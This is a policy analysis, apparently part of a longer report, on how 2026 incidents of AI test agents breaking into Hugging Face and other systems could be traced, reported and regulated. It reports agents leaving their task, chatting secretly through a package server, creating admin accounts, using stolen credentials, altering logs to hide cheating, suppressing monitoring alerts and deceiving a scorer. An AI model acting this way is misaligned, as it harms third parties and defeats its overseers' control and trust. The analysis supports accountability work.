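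OpenAI had warnings much earlier. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. After the server failed on 4 July, investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of it. Even then, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

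OpenAI's main failure was therefore that it did not act on its warnings or pass them on. The dates also show that some employees knew before 7 July that agents had got out, which is relevant to the argument about wilful blindness. A prosecutor would still have to show that somebody suspected the agents were attacking other companies and deliberately avoided finding out.

Other breaches took much longer to come to light.

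| Breach | When it happened | How it came to light | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face's own monitoring | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three incidents | April | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic tried to notify the victims on 27 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | A closer review of old runs | Anthropic disclosed it in September |
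| Google | May | Google's disclosure | 18 September |
| Australian government website | June | OpenAI's review | Public by late September |
| German-language wiki | Spring | Outside researchers | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |

The victim of Anthropic's April incident went at least 88 days without a warning, and up to 117 if the breach happened at the start of the month. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the breach, since it sent its notices four days after starting its review. A legal deadline for notifying victims would have shortened those four days but not the preceding months.

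It is less clear how long the Australian authorities waited, or whether OpenAI told them promptly once it knew. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California alleges OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. OpenAI's spokesperson said around 1 October that the company had notified affected organisations, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, but the statement gave no dates.

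Accounts also differ on how OpenAI learned that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit in November, alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's technical report instead describes an alert from its own security tool on 19 July, after which OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. The report is more detailed and fits the account of how the two companies compared their evidence. But it also shows that OpenAI had read Hugging Face's announcement and contacted the company on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, without suspecting its own agents.

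### Tracing it to an operator

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July by comparing their findings. OpenAI's staff discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. It had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account.

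Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police, who might eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI. But Hugging Face learned the source quickly only because OpenAI investigated its own alert and shared what it found. An operator that wanted to avoid blame could have deleted the files and said nothing.

An ID that links an agent to a responsible company, such as the codes China is planning, makes tracing easier only if the agent presents it. The agents in July logged in with other people's credentials, so Hugging Face's records would have shown the account holders' names. IDs would help against such agents only if websites refused all software without one, and websites would first have to tell such software apart from a person using a browser.

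Inside a company, separate identities are more useful. OpenAI's agents shared one login for the package server, so staff could not tell from the login alone which agent had left a message. If each agent had had its own short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, staff could have traced the messages to particular test runs and cut off those agents. OpenAI removed the shared login from new work on 5 and 6 July. But revoking credentials is not enough if agents have made new ones. On 20 July, responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created for themselves.

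Account owners can help too. The agents found the Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, and the credentials would have been useless if they had expired before July.

### Proving that a limit was crossed

A rule against entering systems without the owner's consent is easier for outsiders to enforce than a duty to keep agents within their task. A victim can usually show without help that an agent lacked *authorisation*, because the victim knows whom it has allowed into its systems. Showing that an agent exceeded its *scope* requires the operator's instructions to the agent, and showing what the operator knew also requires the operator's internal messages.

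The operator's logs are the best evidence of what an agent did, and agents may interfere with them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to hide that they had cheated. The usual defence is to write logs to a separate machine that the agent cannot change. Software can also link the entries so that changes are visible:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>i−1</sub>, *e*<sub>i</sub>)

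Here *e*<sub>i</sub> is a log entry, *h*<sub>i</sub> is a short code for it, and *H* is a hash function, a calculation whose result changes completely if even one character of the input changes. Each code depends on the one before, so an agent that edited an old entry would change every later code, and anyone with a copy of the latest code could detect the edit. If the company gives that copy to an outsider, the outsider can also detect tampering by the company. But matching codes only show that nobody has changed the log since the software wrote it. The codes will still match if the software failed to record an action.

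Approval records show who accepted a risk and what that person knew. They would add little about the break-in, because no one approved it, but would be far more useful for the decisions around it, such as the advice on 27 June to let the test continue and the decision to resume testing on 7 July. A negligence claim over the intrusion might depend on those decisions, which gives companies a reason to keep less detailed records. A law that relies on approval records therefore has to specify what companies must write down and how long they must keep it.

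An independent audit can test a company's account against its records. METR and Redwood Research did this for the July intrusion and found that many agents knew they were outside their task, which reflected poorly on OpenAI. But OpenAI had agreed to the review and supplied the material. An auditor with a legal right to enter, or one that a regulator appoints, could do the same at a company that refused a review.

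None of these tools makes monitoring complete. OpenAI has reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would turn several of these tools into national standards. The bill would give NIST a year to write standards for deploying agents securely, covering continuous checks on what agents do, tests of their reliability and security, and tamper-proof logs (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). Organisations would also keep an up-to-date, machine-readable list of all the agents they run.

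The sponsors argue that many organisations do not know which agents are on their networks. An employee may have started one, or a supplier may have built one into its software. Gottheimer compares the standards to licence plates, which let a police officer or another driver find out who is responsible for a car. According to IANS, he wants organisations to be able to find every agent, verify who built it and cut off its access as soon as something looks wrong. Lawler presents the standards as an alternative to a pause, which he argues would do nothing about the agents already on a hospital's network. Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and several other companies support the bill.

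A good list would help an organisation with a well-organised network spot unknown agents, because any agent not on the list deserves attention. Spotting them would have been harder at Hugging Face, whose business is to let outsiders upload data and run software. The list would have done little for OpenAI, which knew it was running ExploitGym agents. OpenAI needed to know what those agents were doing together, so the logging standard would have been more relevant.

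The bill relies on most operators cooperating. Its standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would press companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them, and CISA would help civilian agencies apply them. Licence plates work partly because the police can stop a car that has none, but the bill gives nobody a similar power over an unlisted agent on the open internet. It had not become law by early December 2026 and faces the same January deadline as the other bills before Congress.

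### A legal registry for agents

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a more ambitious system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. The paper argues that existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether somebody with the right to grant it authority did so.

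Blycha and colleagues propose an independent registry that would tie each agent to at least one legally responsible person or company. The agent would carry a machine-readable legal document stating what it may do. Before each act, software would check it against that document and current law, and block it if it failed. The responsible party could also withdraw the agent's authority, which the proposal calls a legal kill switch.

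If a registered purchasing agent may spend up to £10,000 with approved suppliers, the software could automatically refuse a £12,000 order, record the refusal and notify the company. The software would both contain the rule and enforce it, and a supplier could check that the agent was authorised to place an order before accepting it. Blycha and colleagues also argue that without such a system, companies could not manage or insure against strict liability for agents, because courts would struggle to establish who was responsible.

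Spending limits are easy to check, but many legal duties are not. Whether an intrusion breaks American hacking law can depend on what somebody knew, and whether a precaution was reasonable depends on the circumstances. Software that estimated the answers would sometimes block lawful acts, so the operator would need a quick way to appeal. Blycha and colleagues plan to check some clauses with fixed tests and others by assessing meaning. They list the threat model and testing in practice among the open questions.

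The registry also requires more people to cooperate than the Stop Rogue AI Act does. Operators would have to register their agents and route every important act through the checking software, and other organisations would have to turn unregistered agents away. An agent that escapes through an unknown flaw, as OpenAI's agents did, bypasses that software and does not request access from its target. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that participants outside the system limit the proposal. It is better suited to commerce between businesses that want to trust each other's agents than to dealing with break-ins.

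### Reporting under California's SB 53

California already has a reporting law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that these developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety procedures and send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Only the attorney general can seek penalties from these larger developers, of up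 to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 covers internal use of AI models as well as products on sale. An incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model (statute text on CounselStack). This avoids much of the argument in Europe about unreleased prototypes. But California decided that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

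The definition explains why. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control over a model or by unauthorised access to its weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and rebuilding the machines cost far less than $1 billion. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also qualify, and OpenAI's agents tried to fool a scorer. But the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the statute excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it.

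State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model's uninstructed behaviour increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed. It would have covered the intrusion more readily than SB 53 does, although the state and OpenAI could have argued about how much the risk had increased.

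OpenAI now wants a stronger law as well. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. SB 53's reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that never looks through its old test runs has nothing to report. Required monitoring would address that weakness. OpenAI's wording would cover the Hugging Face incident but probably not the agent that pressed an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, because that agent deceived a person rather than bypassing security. It might also miss the Census case, in which the information was public.

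The reports are mostly for officials. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict access to reports about internal use to staff who need them. This falls short of the public reporting that Chris Painter of METR asked senators for in September. Secrecy protects details that could help an attacker, but it also prevents other developers from learning from the reports, as well as companies trying to understand strange activity in their own networks. A regulator could publish the type of failure and its effects soon after an incident and withhold the technical details until the companies involved have fixed the flaws.

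*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the basic approach of California's SB 53, which lets developers design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives officials the power to check it. Ziosi argues that legislators know too little to fix detailed rules now, and that waiting could leave the public exposed. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Ziosi accepts that California needs more information about serious incidents and needs to get better at assessing what companies tell it.

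On 18 November, California published recommendations for further legislation, including security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). They are not binding until the legislature acts. In Europe, Herbosch considers the Hugging Face intrusion reportable but warns that future incidents may not be (Herbosch 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*).

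### Investigations and lawsuits

The state can act even when SB 53 does not apply. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into security incidents involving the company's models. It also mentions a September letter in which Bonta and a bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately. The letter has no legal force, but it suggests that the officials who would bring these cases do not think their existing powers are enough.

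On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on two grounds. The state alleges that OpenAI violated California's unfair competition law by misleading the public about how closely it controlled its tests. It also alleges public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community, and argues that the danger to everyone with a computer on the internet outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Because the complaint does not charge anyone with hacking, the state does not have to prove that somebody intended the break-in.

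The claim about misleading statements seems easier to prove than the nuisance claim, because the state can compare OpenAI's assurances about secure testing and oversight with its records from May, June and July. To rule on the nuisance claim, a judge would have to decide how much risk from AI research society should accept, which courts may prefer to leave to legislators. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. The complaint about being singled out is fair, but other companies' failures would not make OpenAI's statements accurate.

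The state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. OpenAI has told the attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 cases as one violation each by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack would bring the total to $3.5 million. The court might also use another method, such as counting one violation per misleading statement. The other remedies could matter much more, because the state also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it runs its tests.

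Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

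No court or regulator had publicly imposed a penalty over the incidents by early December 2026. That is not surprising after five months, since large cases against companies often take years. The harm to the companies so far has therefore come from investigations, repairs, delayed work and bad publicity. States may also lose some of their powers. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, and California's attorney general has opposed three federal attempts to restrict state regulation. A federal law that overrode SB 53 might leave general consumer law in place, depending on its wording.

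### Agents run on downloaded models

Nearly everything known about the 2026 incidents comes from large organisations that kept records and chose to publish them. A person who downloads a model and runs an agent on a rented machine may have no logs, no security staff and no reason to report a breach. The model's developer cannot see what the agent does, so if Hugging Face's intruder had been running on a downloaded model, no developer could have raised an alert on 19 July.

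Police would have to rely on the methods they already use against hackers, such as tracing payments, rented servers and reused accounts, which sometimes work, but slowly. The operator might not be a criminal. Somebody could give a downloaded agent a harmless research task and never find out that it had used a stranger's password. If operators had to keep logs, these would help investigators explain such a case, but only after they had found the operator.

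Governments could restrict downloadable models to make agents easier to trace, but this could also hinder people investigating attacks. Hugging Face's investigators needed a downloadable model because commercial ones rejected their requests. The downloadable model also let them keep the stolen credentials on their own machines. Commercial developers could make investigators less dependent on downloadable models by giving verified security teams access to models with fewer filters, ideally before an emergency.

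### Breaches across borders

The Australian case shows that how easily investigators can get evidence depends on where the operator is. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so California can demand its documents and include the access to Australian websites in its own lawsuit. Australian investigators would ordinarily need help from American authorities to obtain the same records. Both countries belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty under which members help one another collect electronic evidence. A member preparing a full request for records can ask another member to have them preserved for at least 60 days in the meantime.

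Sharing evidence across borders helps only if the records still exist. Anthropic could find its April incident in late July because it had kept the logs of its old test runs. A company that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had no record of the incident to find or to give a foreign investigator. Rules on how long operators must keep agents' logs may therefore help cross-border cases as much as a new treaty would.

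The convention's offence of illegal access requires intent, so a country could struggle to use it against a company whose agent broke in uninstructed. China does not belong to the convention, so if a Chinese company's agent entered an American network, or the reverse, the victim's government would depend on diplomacy or on the operator having offices or assets within its reach. A government can likewise enforce a shutdown order only against someone it can reach.

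### Regulators and companies' own records

Even within its own jurisdiction, a regulator relies mostly on what the company discloses. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. Now that the state has sued, a judge can order OpenAI to hand over more, which is one advantage of a lawsuit over an informal inquiry.

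The more than 80 losses of control suggest that many incidents may be undisclosed, since the Mitiga executive counted only about 30 public cases across four developers. The two numbers measure different things, because an agent can escape its developer's control without touching anyone else's system. Outsiders cannot work out how many of the 80 affected a third party without the details that California says OpenAI withheld.

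Regulators also need people who can understand the records. Of those who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports. These moves spread knowledge between the state and the companies it oversees, but they also mean that the two compete for experts.

Employees can reduce some of this dependence. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue over retaliation. An engineer who had disagreed with the 27 June decision to let ExploitGym continue could have given officials information that no published report yet contained. But because the protection concerns catastrophic risk, the engineer would have had to judge whether agents misusing a package server came close to that.
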